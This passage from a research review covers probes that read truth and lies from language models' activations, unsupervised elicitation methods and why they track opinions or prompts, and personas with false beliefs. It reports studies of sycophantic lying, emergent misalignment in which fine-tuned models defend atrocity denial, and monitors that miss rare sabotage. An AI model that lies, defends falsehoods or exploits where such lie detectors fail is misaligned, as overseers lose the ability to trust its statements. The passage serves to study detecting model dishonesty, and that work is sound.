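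A direction that detects falsehoods well may be bad at preventing them. The researchers moved the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along each direction while it processed factual questions. They measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, the specific directions raised this ratio by about 5 percent, and the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. Steering had little effect on questions where the model already gave the wrong answer a higher probability, so it mainly strengthened or weakened knowledge that the model was using anyway. The general direction may have done worse because it is a mixture of specific ones, only some of which influence the answer.

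### Post-training moves sycophancy away from other falsehoods

Probes trained on facts detect sycophantic lies better in base models than in chat models. With the ethical statements left out of the training data, the probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, compared with 0.59 and 0.62 in the respective chat versions. Base models thus represent giving in to a user as somewhat similar to stating a falsehood, and post-training reduces the similarity.

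Ying and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but their experiment shows only that the two changes occur together. The effect is also less robust in Alibaba's Qwen models, where it appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights. Even in base models, a score of 0.74 is too low for reliable detection.

### Facts that a model recalls and answers it has to compute

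Truth directions become less reliable when a model has to compute whether a statement is true. Poulis and colleagues tested this with statements about cities of increasing difficulty. A probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" transferred well to negated statements and to pairs of facts joined by "and". It did much worse on statements that exactly two out of five listed cities are in Germany, although these depend on the same kind of fact.

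Training on a harder task didn't solve the problem. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. With two cities, the model can apparently compare two facts without counting. Performance began to fall at three cities.

Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes worked well on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, but a probe trained on sums with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on sums with three. Correct and incorrect sums also separated in later layers than true and false statements of recalled facts, as one would expect if the model needs more steps to compute a sum.

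Computed answers are a useful test because the exact statements probably never appeared in the training text, so a model that only stored what people had written couldn't look them up. The weaker results could mean that the models were relying on stored text, or more simply that, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, they couldn't solve the harder problems. Poulis and colleagues didn't measure whether the models could solve them. They also note that harder statements were longer, which may have affected the probes.

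### Statements that are neither true nor false

A model may not represent a statement as either true or false, but a probe with only those two categories will still assign it one of them. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) added a third category of statements about invented things, such as a claim that the city of Staakess is in Marbate. They tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Older probes often labelled these statements true or false with high confidence, even when allowed to abstain.

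The researchers' own probe learned a separate direction for each category and used every word in the sentence instead of only the last. It handled the third category better and transferred better between topics. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which they would be if there were a single truth direction. But the third category may partly reflect the unfamiliar names, and the researchers say these invented examples need further checks before they can stand in for real uncertainty.

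Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad raise a more general problem with labels. People can check on a map that Bissau is not in Congo, so they label that statement false, but Bissau may never have appeared in a model's training data. Training a probe on such labels pushes it toward human knowledge rather than the model's. If a model knew more than people, the labels would instead miss some of what it knew. Training a probe without labels avoids depending on people's answers, but the probe still has to distinguish truth from other regular features of the text.

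### Context changes the result

Earlier sentences can change how a probe classifies a later one, and sometimes they should. Schouten and colleagues showed Llama-2-7B answers to school science questions, with and without relevant premises before them. One logistic-regression probe, trained without premises, assigned the answers an average probability of 0.50 when no premise was present. Supporting premises raised the average to 0.78, and contradicting premises lowered it to 0.24.

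Irrelevant text also had a large effect on the probe's truth score. When the researchers replaced the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters, the score moved about as much as it had with the original. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved this error.

Instruction tuning made the later layers of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, more sensitive to whether an earlier sentence called a premise correct or incorrect. Schouten and colleagues think this kind of post-training may lead a model to treat a claim it was just given as true, even if it would otherwise represent that claim as false. The probe's output would then reflect the most recent claim in the text.

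The wording of a prompt also affects truth directions. Poulis and colleagues found that asking "Is the following correct?" before a statement made the truth directions for recalled facts nearly perpendicular to those found without the question. Perpendicular probes can still classify statements the same way, so transfer is a better test. In some layers, the probes for single facts did much worse when the question was present. But the question also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts, so instructions don't simply add noise.

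### A truth direction can come from consensus

A network can develop a truth direction even if "true" means only "what the training text usually says". *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed this in an artificial world where each subject has one correct attribute, just as France has one capital, Paris. Each training example pairs each of two subjects with an attribute. Both attributes are correct with probability ρ and random otherwise.

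Checking the first attribute helps a network predict the second, because if the first is wrong, the example is unreliable and the second is probably random too. In a world with very many attributes, knowing whether an example is reliable saves H(ρ) bits on the second prediction, where H is the binary entropy used earlier for labelling errors. The saving is one bit if half the examples are reliable and about 0.08 bits if 99 percent are.

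A one-layer transformer trained on 99 percent reliable examples memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. A direction separating true from false emerged only after about 7,500 batches, at roughly the same time as the network became less confident after a false first attribute. The network's only information about truth was frequency, so if most examples had given France the wrong capital, it would have treated the wrong one as true.

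The artificial world is far simpler than real text, and Ravfogel and colleagues present the mechanism they describe in it as one possible mechanism among others. Llama-3-8B behaves similarly, though. It assigned the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones, and moving its activations along the truth direction tended to restore some of the lost probability.

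Fine-tuning can also change which claims lie on the "true" side of a truth direction. *Social Priors* (2026) tested a fixed truth direction from Qwen3-32B on 15 models fine-tuned on texts that described different worlds. The direction still separated ordinary true and false statements, with a median AUROC of 0.96. In all 12 cases the researchers could test, negating claims from a model's own world moved them toward "false", while negating claims from rival worlds moved them toward "true". The direction seems to follow what a model's training text treats as true, which usually matches what is true.

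Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", and Bao and colleagues expect that probes capture an overlap of the two. Most later experiments don't separate them either. Negated statements separate truth from word association, and computed answers separate it from memorised sentences, but anyone who checked these statements would agree with the labels. The sycophantic set separates the model's own answer from a user's belief, and the expectation-inverted set separates literal truth from what a prompt requests. Ordinary truth probes fail on both sets, but one user's opinion is not a human consensus, and neither is a prompt's request.

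*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* comes closer to separating truth from belief by testing falsehoods that people believed in the past. A probe that distinguished these from other falsehoods was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe, which suggests that the model represents past belief and truth separately. But perpendicular probes can still give similar outputs. Most people today also know that these beliefs are false, so a direction for present-day consensus would classify them as false too.

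A more direct test would train a probe on uncontroversial facts and apply it to misconceptions that are common now. On Gapminder's vaccination question, a truth direction would rank the correct answer, 85 percent, above the lower figures, while a direction for public belief would rank it below them. The test should include only questions that the model can answer correctly, a filter that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applies in its tests of role-play. TruthfulQA contains many suitable misconceptions, but Namjoo and colleagues found that its true and false answers differ in style, so a new test would have to word both kinds of answer similarly. Even if the probe clearly favored the true answers, it might be tracking expert belief.

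## Unsupervised probes that found a character's opinion

An *unsupervised* probe is trained without human labels, so it can't reproduce the labellers' mistakes, but its designers need another way to specify what it should detect.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which looks for a direction in a model's activations that follows the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researchers expected few features other than truth to follow this rule. They hoped CCS would reveal what a model knows even when the model imitates human errors or writes falsehoods that raters can't detect.

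### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS needs a set of yes/no questions but not their answers.

1. *Build contrast pairs.* The researchers give each question both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version is true and the other false, and nobody has to know which.
2. *Normalise the activations.* The most obvious difference between the versions is the last word. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions.
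3. *Train the probe.* A linear probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Gradient descent adjusts the probe to lower its average loss over all the pairs.
4. *Answer the questions.* The probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and a result above 0.5 counts as "yes".

The loss for one pair is

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is the *consistency* term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the loss also has a *confidence* term, which is zero only when one of the probabilities is 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the loss is 0.25 because of the confidence term.

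The loss doesn't determine which side of the direction means "true". A probe that gives 1 to every false statement and 0 to every true one also has zero loss. Burns and colleagues scored both readings on each test set and reported the better one. Choosing the better one requires the correct answers, and it ensures that the reported accuracy can't fall below 50 percent. They suggest using conjunctions to choose without labels. If two statements lie on opposite sides, joining them with "and" makes a false statement, so the side where the joined statement lands is the false one.

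### A small gain over the models' own answers

The researchers tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or choosing the likelier ending of a story. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On the other five models, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after an adjustment that made them choose each option equally often. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. The average gain of 4 points from CCS varied widely between models. CCS did almost 13 points better than the answers of T5, a Google model, but 2 points worse than those of RoBERTa.

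One experiment tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions answered incorrectly. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of the CCS probe on its activations rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. But the prompt failed to mislead most of the models, and Burns and colleagues noticed that starting with correct answers had a similar effect. The prompt may have lowered accuracy because it was unusual, not because the model imitated the errors.

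None of these results separates truth from human belief, since people can classify film reviews and finish stories too.

### Any yes/no feature passes the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Substituting these values gives:

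- Consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
- Confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0
- The probe's answer: ½ · [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its output for every question is whatever the rule h assigns. Suppose h is 1 whenever a question has an even number of letters. "Are cats birds?" has 12 letters, so the probe's output is yes, with zero loss. The rule could also be what most people believe. For the question of whether more than 80 percent of one-year-olds get a vaccine, a probe for public belief would give 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No", also with zero loss.

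A second theorem covers trained probes, which give probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. For any trained probe and any set of yes/no answers, subtracting both of the probe's probabilities from 1 wherever the two disagree produces a probe that gives the chosen answers and has the same loss. For example, a pair with 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. For this theorem, Farquhar and colleagues corrected the confidence term, which had rewarded probabilities near 0 but not those near 1.

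The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can use only what the activations contain, and a model may have no direction for whether the number of letters is even. Like Friedl and colleagues' theorem about training, these results rule out a guarantee. Which feature a probe learns in practice depends on the method's biases, and only experiments can show which one it is.

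### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues began with film reviews and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS had classified the unmodified reviews well, but its accuracy fell to about 50 percent on the modified ones. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy. Two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data also identified the word.

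It may seem odd that the word could pass a test of consistency, since it is the same in both versions of a pair. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation: the model may also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" followed by "Banana". Suppose one activation has these values:

| Last word | "Positive" version | "Negative" version | After normalisation |
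|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 5 | −5 | 2 and −2 |
| Shed | 1 | −1 | −2 and 2 |

The "positive" versions average 3 and the "negative" versions average −3. Subtracting each group's average leaves the two versions in a pair with opposite values, and only the added word determines which is higher. A probe that reads this activation is consistent and confident, but its answers don't depend on the review.

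### Alice's opinion

To make the test more realistic, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the random words with an opinion. The new prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave her view of each review, which was chosen at random, and asked for the model's view. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's view accurately but did badly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was less affected at first, but it showed much the same pattern when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

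The probes may not have found a representation of Alice's belief. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one in her opinion. Either way, the probes' answers follow her opinion instead of the review.

The researchers also tested an opinion that Alice hadn't stated. They gave Chinchilla short texts and had it choose between two topics for each one. In the examples before each text, Alice chose correctly except when the topic was a company, where she gave the wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted the wrong answer for companies but still did well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

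This result is harder to interpret because the prompt ended with a statement about which choice Alice makes. If she always avoids companies, the statement that she makes the wrong choice is true, so a probe that predicted her choice might have been tracking the truth of that statement. Laurito and colleagues also failed to reproduce the effect on three other models.

### The same question under different prompts

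Small changes in a prompt's wording can have a similar effect, even when they add no opinion. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues found that the unsupervised probes did better when the prompt included the Professor Smith instructions that had made GPT-3 more truthful. The probes did about as well with the same instructions without the professor, so the improvement didn't depend on a named character. On two other models, the prompt's effect was less systematic.

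Laurito and colleagues repeated this test with Mistral-7B and a dataset of common claims. Adding the instructions raised the accuracy of the simplest unsupervised method from 66 to 79 percent. A probe trained with labels scored 81 percent with or without the instructions. The activations contained about as much information about truth either way, but the instructions made it easier to find without labels.

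### Why the most prominent feature wins

The simplest unsupervised method is *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. Researchers apply it to the difference between the two versions of each pair. PCA doesn't use the rule that probabilities should add up to 1, yet Burns and colleagues found that it reached 70.1 percent accuracy, compared with 71.2 percent for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues showed that the two methods also agree on individual questions more often than expected from their accuracies alone. For example, two unrelated methods that are each right 80 percent of the time should agree on 68 percent of yes/no questions, because both would be right on 64 percent and both wrong on 4 percent.

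Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explained the similarity between CCS and PCA by removing one term of the CCS loss at a time. On five datasets where CCS scored between 87 and 100 percent, probes trained for consistency alone scored 60 to 70 percent, while probes trained for confidence alone scored 81 to 100 percent. A linear probe gives extreme probabilities most easily along a direction where the activations vary a lot, so the confidence term pushes it towards the same directions that PCA finds. Those directions often represent truth when the two versions of a pair differ in little else.

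Schouten and Bloem's alternative to CCS measures consistency relative to how much the activations vary along a direction. It performs about as well and has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on random starting values. But a feature such as Alice's opinion can vary a lot and still be consistent, so this change doesn't help identify whose belief a probe has found.

Beliefs are a particular problem because they obey the same logic as truth. Someone who thinks a review is positive also thinks it isn't negative. Collin Burns suggested that a model might contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities would help a model predict text from the internet.

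The unsupervised methods found a feature more prominent than truth, but the experiments don't show that the models lacked a representation of truth. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, Chinchilla's activations split mainly by her view, but within each group they still separated positive reviews from negative ones. In Mistral-7B, a probe trained with labels classified reviews in such prompts with 85 percent accuracy.

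### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove prominent distractions before training the probe. Their method, *cluster normalisation*, averages the activations of the two versions of each pair. The average keeps what the versions share, such as a final "Banana", and should cancel what differs between them, including which one is true. The researchers then cluster the pairs by these averages and normalise each cluster separately.

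In the example with Banana and Shed, normalising the two groups separately turns all four values into zero, so the probe can't use the word. A truth feature survives as long as each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews. The results on Mistral-7B were:

| Distraction | Method | Standard | Cluster normalisation | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
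| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Cluster normalization worked well for random words and helped CCS with Alice's opinion, though Alice distracted these models less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. It didn't reduce sensitivity to the prompt. Laurito and colleagues say that it can't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge that the model simulates. A popular misconception is harder to remove than "Banana" because it affects which of the two versions of a statement seems true, and averaging the two versions cancels that difference.

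### Searching for coherent labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for a whole set of labels that makes sense together. Their algorithm, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), uses a base model's own predictions to score a set of labels:

score = α · (sum of log P(each label, given all the others)) − (number of contradictions)

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts of the score. Suppose the model has to label the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with the reverse of each. To be consistent, it must label one claim in each pair true. The score is highest when the labels follow a single concept that the model recognises, and the word "harmless" makes the model more likely to label the claims favouring honesty and correct code as true.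 The model's knowledge of the concept therefore helps determine which claim in each pair is labelled "true", which the CCS loss does not determine.

ICM searches for labels step by step, because trying every combination would take too long. It typically starts with eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck with early mistakes. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned or prompted the base model with the finished labels. They compared the result with CCS and with the same model given reference labels.

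| Task | ICM | Reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers in TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | |

The reference labels for helpfulness came from single human annotators, while the other reference labels were the correct answers. People were right only about 60 percent of the time on the blog posts, so ICM recovered an ability of the model that its human judges lacked. This is the clearest sign that such methods can go beyond the beliefs of the people who would otherwise supply the labels.

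Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. But ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

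Part of the TruthfulQA score comes from a leak of the correct answers, so the score is weaker evidence than it seems that truth is a more coherent pattern than popular misconception. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the check for contradictions used the correct answers. It forced answers to a question to share a label whenever their true labels matched. If four wrong cities appeared as answers to one question, recognising one of them as wrong was enough to label all four. Wen and colleagues found that removing the check made results on this benchmark only moderately worse, so the leak doesn't explain the whole score. The labels may also have followed a pattern in the style of the true answers.

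Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM and found that much simpler methods do almost as well. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the performance gap between using no examples and using many correct ones. Feeding the model's predictions back as new examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83 to 100 percent. A base model apparently learns more about what the task is from the labels than about the answers. Increasing the number of training examples from 2,000 to about 30,000 improved results with correct labels by about 10 more points, but mostly didn't help the unsupervised methods.

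Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, connect these methods to the argument about simplicity by proving that maximising a score closely related to ICM's amounts to choosing labels with a short description, with length measured by the pretrained model. They guarantee accuracy only to the extent that the model approximates the process that generates the right labels. If a shared misconception is easier for a model trained on human text to predict than the truth, the most coherent labels may be the mistaken ones.

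### Tests with features more prominent than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested probes and prompting methods on data with distracting features. Instead of ICM, they used a method that takes less compute, feeding predictions back as examples. One test gave Llama 3.1 8B a mathematics problem with a right and a wrong solution, and added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods, compared with less than 5 points for extra punctuation in one solution and less than 2 for a change of tense. Someone's opinion was therefore a much stronger distraction than writing style. Cluster normalisation made no appreciable difference to either CCS or PCA in the professor test.

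The same thing happened with opinions the researchers hadn't added. They used political statements that a fact-checking website had rated, choosing labels so that political leaning was unrelated to accuracy. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method gave labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exception was a combination of many PCA directions, but combining directions didn't help in a similar test on toxic comments. The researchers also trained a probe on labelled comparisons of numbers, hoping it would transfer to harder questions, but it followed political leaning too.

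A good method should be uncertain about questions that have no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements and found that the methods were often about as confident on the politics as on the mathematics. According to their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the method that reuses predictions as examples ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct.

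Unsupervised methods also did poorly when malicious examples were rare. In a test on sequences of computer commands, at least 99 percent of the training examples were harmless, as they might be when developers look for occasional sabotage. No unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75 for separating harmless sequences from malicious ones. The probe trained on labelled number comparisons reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because they had the correct labels. Developers would rely on unsupervised methods mainly where nobody has such labels, and a probe that tracked an opinion instead of the truth could go unnoticed there until it caused serious harm.

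## Personas with outdated or false beliefs

A language model can answer as a flat-earther in one conversation and as an astronomer in the next. If it only selects a speaker to suit the context, it may have no view of its own. It may instead keep one representation of what is true, whichever character it plays. Researchers can test this by having a model play a character with false beliefs and checking whether its activations change along with its answers.

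### Truthful sources as a single character

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models also learn to tell truth from falsehood by modelling speakers. No source is right about everything, so a model can't learn a general notion of truth by imitating any one source. But reliable sources may resemble each other, for instance in their formal style and the facts they agree on. A model that grouped them into a *truthful persona* could then answer as that persona on a new subject.

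Joshi and colleagues tested this with Alpaca, an early LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Before Alpaca answered a TruthfulQA question, a linear probe on its activations predicted whether the answer would be true. The probe's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65 percent, better than guessing but far from reliable. Because the activations came from the question alone, the researchers think the activations reflect the question's style or false assumptions.

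Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After Alpaca was trained on true answers to 80 percent of the questions, its share of true answers to the rest rose from 39 to 74 percent, according to an automatic judge. Training on false answers lowered it to 10 percent. The training facts don't help with the test questions, and a quarter as many examples worked about as well, so the model probably switched to a way of answering that it already had. That way of answering could be a truthful persona, or it could be the benchmark's style, since "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. The untruthful way of answering transferred more clearly than the truthful one to 83 misconceptions from another benchmark. Untruthful training lowered the score on these from 54 to 31 percent, while truthful training raised it only to 59 percent, which is within the margin of error.

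To control the training data, the researchers also trained small transformers on equations by invented speakers. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one to count as true. In one corpus, some speakers nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each of the main speakers was right about some operators and wrong about others. The researchers then tested the models on equations in which a truthful speaker used an operator that this speaker had never used in training. Models trained on the first corpus gave the true result, but those trained on the second tended to give the false one, because the most similar speaker had been wrong about that operator.

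This shows how a model can generalize a group's reliability from one subject to another, but not how it could identify which group is reliable. The true and false meanings were interchangeable, so the network learned two consistent groups with no evidence of which was right. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept. Their hypothesis also predicts that models won't generalize truthfully to contexts where the training text contains no true statements. A model using a truthful persona is therefore closer to simulating well-informed people than to tracking truth.

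The network's activations encoded both the true and the false answer, whichever speaker an equation named. Probes recovered the true answer in 92 to 100 percent of cases and the false one in 79 to 96 percent, compared with about 46 and 25 percent for the results of unrelated operations. The network seems to compute both answers and then select one, much as Maia-2 retained the information it needed to play well while imitating a weak player.

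### Playing Darwin without believing in the aether

A model can adopt a persona without being given a name for it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* describes a finding by Jan Betley and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on archaic bird names makes it adopt the character of someone living in the 1800s. Biographical facts in a prompt can have a similar effect. Given 32 first-person facts about an unnamed historical figure, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its identity as if it were that figure about half the time. With four facts, it almost never did.

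The role-play study tested whether such a character also changes what the model represents as true. It used ten historical figures and five typical people of a period, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each one, the researchers generated 120 falsehoods that the person would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. For example, Darwin would probably have believed that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. Both sets are false, so their actual truth can't explain a difference in how the model represents them.

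The researchers gave the models these characters through prompts, biographical facts and two kinds of training. *Persona fine-tuning* used 300 answers written in character. For *character training*, they first trained the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's outlook, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

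They scored statements with truth probes on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. The *lift* is how far a group of falsehoods moves towards 1. To test behaviour, they wrote a false claim as the model's own answer and then objected that many experts disagree. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

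| Training | Change on the probe's scale | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 (believed minus rejected) | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe figures are only roughly comparable. The figure for character training is the difference between believed and rejected falsehoods, not a direct increase. The figure for emergent misalignment covers denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the behavioural rates for emergent misalignment cover 13 kinds of statement.

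Persona fine-tuning changed what the model said far more than its representation of truth. The model identified as its character in 98.4 percent of answers, yet falsehoods the character believed reached only 0.43 on the probe's scale, compared with 0.86 for true statements the character would have accepted. When challenged, the model defended 64.9 percent of those true statements but only 14.2 percent of the falsehoods. It often withdrew a claim while still speaking in character, so the low defense rate doesn't mean it had dropped the role.

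Character training had a deeper effect. The model became 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern truths, and at layer 56, later in the network, the difference between believed and rejected falsehoods was 0.20. This estimate depends on the probe: the difference was 0.04 with the original model's probe and 0.39 when the researchers kept that probe's direction but recalibrated its scale on the trained model. All these estimates are positive, so training probably changed what the model represents as true somewhat, though the effect was smaller in Qwen 3 8B.

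### How a large gap can go with a small lift

The role-play study also reports a gap of 0.93 between believed and rejected falsehoods after persona fine-tuning. This gap can be much larger than the lift of 0.05 because it is in the probe's raw units and measures how differently the two groups of statements moved, not whether either became "true".

At layer 30, the probe's scores fell for every kind of statement once the model took on a character. Scores for simple true statements fell by 2.55, rejected falsehoods by 1.67 and believed falsehoods by only 0.07. Believed falsehoods ended up far above rejected ones because their scores barely changed while the others fell. The general fall probably comes from the changed format and context, since it also affected plain truths. With a probe retrained on the fine-tuned model, the gap at layer 56 disappeared (−0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1).

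Some of the gap also has little to do with the character's own beliefs. The gap was 0.88 when Llama received biographical facts about the right person, 0.67 when the facts were about other people in the study, and 0.33 when they were encyclopaedia-style facts about unrelated subjects. Old-fashioned claims may fit better after any biographical text. In Qwen 3 8B, however, only facts about the right person produced a clear positive gap.

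The truth probe might also have been detecting what the character would say, but its scores suggest otherwise. They averaged −1.10 for falsehoods the character believed and −0.97 for falsehoods it rejected, compared with +0.41 for true statements from the same period. A separate probe distinguished the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones with 95.2 percent accuracy and was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe (cosine similarity −0.003), though the angle is weaker evidence than the scores.

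The probe therefore ranked errors that whole societies once accepted no higher than errors that informed people of the time rejected. A probe that measured how often people have asserted something would probably have ranked the accepted errors higher. This is good evidence that the model represents "people believed this then" separately from "this is true", although a probe that tracked present-day consensus would give the same ranking. In the character training results, 61 percent of the gap in Llama remained after the researchers removed the direction for past belief from the activations, so most of the gap didn't come from the probe detecting the character's opinions.

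### A character that shifts the truth direction

Emergent misalignment raised the probe's scores by 0.29 for denial of atrocities, 0.27 for praise of those responsible and 0.16 for conspiracy theories. The increase for ordinary factual errors was only 0.01, so the model hadn't become confused about facts in general. The truth direction had changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.58 to the original, but the original probe showed an even larger increase for denial, 0.48.

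The amount of training doesn't explain the difference from role-play. Both models were trained on 7,049 examples with the same settings, but the lift was 0.44 for emergent misalignment and 0.17 for fine-tuning on answers in the character of Ada Lovelace. When challenged, the misaligned model defended 45.8 percent of its claims and the Lovelace model defended 3.3 percent. However, the misaligned models also defended harmless factual errors at high rates, even though the probe's scores for those errors had hardly changed. Their persistence under challenge therefore partly reflects a general tendency to defend their claims, and is weaker evidence of belief than the probe results.

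Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that models can also become misaligned while keeping a true belief. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers. As the wrong answers to mathematics problems became more absurd, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 to over 60 percent. They then trained models to assert single false facts about recent events. All the models learned to assert the false fact, but the most misaligned were those whose activations still ranked the true fact well above it. Excluding one outlier, the correlation between this gap and misalignment across facts was 0.96 on one set of test questions.

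The two findings concern different claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured belief in a fact that the training contradicted, while the role-play study measured claims about atrocities, a topic the medical advice didn't cover. A model might keep the true fact, learn that it is playing a dishonest character, and take on that character's other views. Neither study tests this whole sequence, but the persona measurements fit the guess, since training on wrong answers moved the models most towards dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism.

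### True and false answers under the same persona

If a model keeps a default view while it plays a character, a good probe should find that view in the character's answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested this with 15 personas who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona, for a total of 8,916 responses. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the persona answered wrongly.

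In the simplest test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. A probe can then succeed by recognising the persona's prompt, because every answer after it is false. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the persona's prompt, so that only the answers differed. Three further tests set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- *Likelihood*: a game awards points for wrong answers, which makes the wrong answer more probable.
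- *Persona belief*: the prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to disagree with her.
- *Compliance*: the prompt demands square brackets, and the probe compares a correct "(13)" with an incorrect "[11]" as answers to 7 + 6.

The table gives AUROC scores on Llama 3.3 70B for eight older probes, one of them in two versions, and for a new one.

| Training data for the probe | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
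|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
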